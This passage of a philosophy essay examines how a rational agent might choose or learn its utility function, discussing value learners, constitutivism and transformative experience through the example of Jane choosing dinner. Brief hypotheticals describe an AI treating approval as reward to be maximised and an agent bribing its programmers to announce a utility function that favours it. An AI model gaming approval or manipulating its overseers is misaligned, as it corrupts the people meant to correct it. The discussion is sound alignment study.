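The step from Jane's own future to other agents repeats the parity argument, and Jane can resist it in the same way. Michael Bukowski has argued that Smith's premises are indefensible, while *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against him. Enoch's *Constitutivism* critically examines Smith's view and refers to Enoch's own "shmagency" objection to such theories. A "shmagent" is very like an agent but lacks the desires that ideal agents supposedly must have. If Jane learns that she is a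 shmagent, she can ask why she should want to be an agent instead. Similarly, a tapeworm that spared its host would be a poor parasite, but this would not give it a reason to do more harm.

Critics can also object that anyone who excludes U_J has built a morality into the word "rational". Jane could stop calling herself rational and still eat her hamburger. Smith can fairly answer that he argued for his moral conclusions instead of assuming them, but he still has to explain why falling short of the standard for agents should matter to her. A more modest theorist might exclude only functions like the Tuesday man's. This would avoid most of the objection, since few people would see his attitude to Tuesdays as a moral matter, but it would still allow Jane to hold either U_J or U_A.

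### An agent that is uncertain what to value

A designer who cannot say which function is right can build the uncertainty into the agent. *Learning What to Value* (2011), by Daniel Dewey, proposes "value learners", which try to maximise a utility function that they do not know at first. Dewey, in *Value loading*, describes such an agent as choosing the action a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(u is correct | w)

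The first sum is over possible worlds, each weighted by its probability given the agent's evidence e and the action. The second is over candidate utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is correct in that world. Dewey's example is an AI that completely trusts its programmers. In a world where they have said that cake is better than death, the correct function is certain to rank cake above death.

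A value learner differs from an agent like AIXI in how it uses approval. *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of value learning, gives the example of an owner who sometimes calls an AI's behaviour "friendly". An AI that treats the word as a reward tries to hear it as often as possible, while a value learner treats it as a clue to what the owner values and may do things for which it does not expect to hear the word.

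Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 that U_J is correct and 0.4 that U_A is. Her dinners then score:

Hamburger: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−47) = −17

Vegetables: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1

She orders the vegetables, although she thinks U_J is more likely to be correct. She would do so with any credence in U_A above 1/25, because she has so much more to lose if U_A is correct. Similarly, if the Tuesday man has a credence above 1/100 that Tuesdays count like other days, he should prefer 1 unit of pain on Wednesday to 100 on Tuesday. Some people may react to him as they do because they think he is too confident.

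However, if we divide U_A by 100, it still represents the same preferences, but the scores change:

Hamburger: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−0.47) ≈ 1.61

Vegetables: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

Jane now orders the hamburger, and would change her mind only if her credence in U_A reached about 0.81. Both functions count pleasure in the same units, which could be a reason to keep the original figures, but that reason isn't available to an agent divided between pleasure and postage stamps. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) argues that utility functions face practical and conceptual problems when an agent has several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another.

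Putting both functions on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem either, because Jane's choice would then depend on meals that are not on the menu. If we consider only the two dinners, the hamburger scores 0.6 and the vegetables 0.4. If we stretch the scale to include the food poisoning and the superb curry we imagined earlier, the hamburger scores 0.39 and the vegetables 0.67.

Dewey's approach gives an agent a reason to learn about values. With the original scale, Jane would order vegetables at each of 100 dinners, for a total of 100. If a week on a farm would show her for certain which utility function was correct, her expected total would rise to 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220, so she would go. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent stayed away from the farm because it judged everything by the utility function it already had.

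An agent can want to learn which utility function is correct without wanting to learn it honestly. Suppose that "correct" means whatever Jane's programmers announce, and that she can bribe them. She can expect 300 if they announce U_J, but only 220 if she waits for an honest answer, so she bribes them to announce U_J. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some types of agents have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

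The designer also has to decide what counts as evidence about values. *Value learners and wireheading*, a discussion of Dewey's proposal, points out that his agent already comes with rules for updating its credences in the different utility functions. A cow's distress sounds the same whether U_J or U_A is correct, so Jane can learn from it only if the designer has specified that such sounds support U_A. Two value learners with different rules could therefore spend the same week on the farm and end up with different values without either making an error. *Superintelligence 21* lists the choice of a value learner's initial credences as an open question. A designer who doesn't want to choose a utility function still has to choose these credences, a scale and a rule for learning.

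### An agent with no preferences

*A question on rationality*, a post on LessWrong, asks what could guide an agent's choice of preferences if it had none to begin with. Its example is a perfectly rational man with a genetic tendency to abuse alcohol who gains the power to edit his own code. He deletes the craving, then goes on deleting "inefficient" goals until only self-preservation is left. The first deletion makes sense if drinking interferes with other things he wants. But if he also cares about his friends, deleting that concern means losing something he values. A goal can be inefficient only by the standard of another goal, so rationality would not lead him to keep only self-preservation unless he already wanted it above everything else.

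An agent with no preferences has no such standard. Every outcome is equally good to her, including those of adopting U_J, adopting U_A and staying as she is. Uncertainty doesn't help if she is equally uncertain about everything. If she gives credence 0.5 to U_J and 0.5 to its exact opposite, the hamburger scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0, and so does every other option. *Universal Intelligence* allows that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but holds that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

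We could give the agent a criterion for choosing a utility function, such as "adopt the function that will produce the most pleasure overall". But she would need a second criterion to justify using that one rather than "adopt the function that will produce the most pleasure for you", and a third to justify the second. If the series never ends, she never has a basis for choosing, however fast she can calculate. If it circles back to a criterion she has already used, she can justify almost anything, just as she could use either U_J or U_A to justify keeping that same function. If it stops, the last criterion is one she did not choose.

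Smith would stop the regress at the nature of agency, and a Humean would stop it at whatever the agent happens to want. Beliefs also have to start from something unchosen. AIXI does not choose its prior, and without one it could learn nothing. The regress shows that no agent can choose all of its standards, but some starting points are still better than others, and the dogmatic prior is worse than most.

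### An agent whose values will change

People already have preferences, but they can often foresee having different ones. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed experiences that teach people something they could not have known in advance and change what they care about. Her main real example is having a child, and a fanciful one is becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, your friends who have become vampires all say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. You cannot tell how good the new life would be for you, and it is unclear whether to judge it by your present values or by a vampire's. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle which values to use, since Jane would be glad afterwards about almost any pill that changed what she wanted.

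Paul suggested that people might choose such an experience to discover who they would become, but that helps only someone who already values discovery. Richard Pettigrew treated not knowing what the experience is like as ordinary uncertainty. On his view, a person can assign probabilities to the different utilities parenthood might have for her. An ideal agent could do the same, since unlimited computing power would not tell her what being a parent is like.

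For the change in values, Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should use a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities:

U(x) = w_past · U_past(x) + w_now · U_now(x) + w_future · U_future(x)

Suppose Jane held U_A as a student, holds U_J now and expects to keep it. If her past, present and future utilities get weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the hamburger scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−47) = −2 and the vegetables score 1. She orders the vegetables because of a view she gave up years ago. If we divided U_A by 100, the hamburger would again score higher, so Pettigrew's average needs the utility functions to share a common scale as much as Dewey's formula does.

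The two calculations look alike, but Dewey's agent asks which utility function is correct, while Pettigrew's asks how much each part of a life should count. Jane might be sure that her student self was wrong and still think she owes that self something, perhaps because she is living on money the student saved. If she gives all the weight to her present self, she will order the hamburger and refuse any pill that would only change what she orders. She cannot settle the weights by asking what she values, because her student self and her present self would give different answers.
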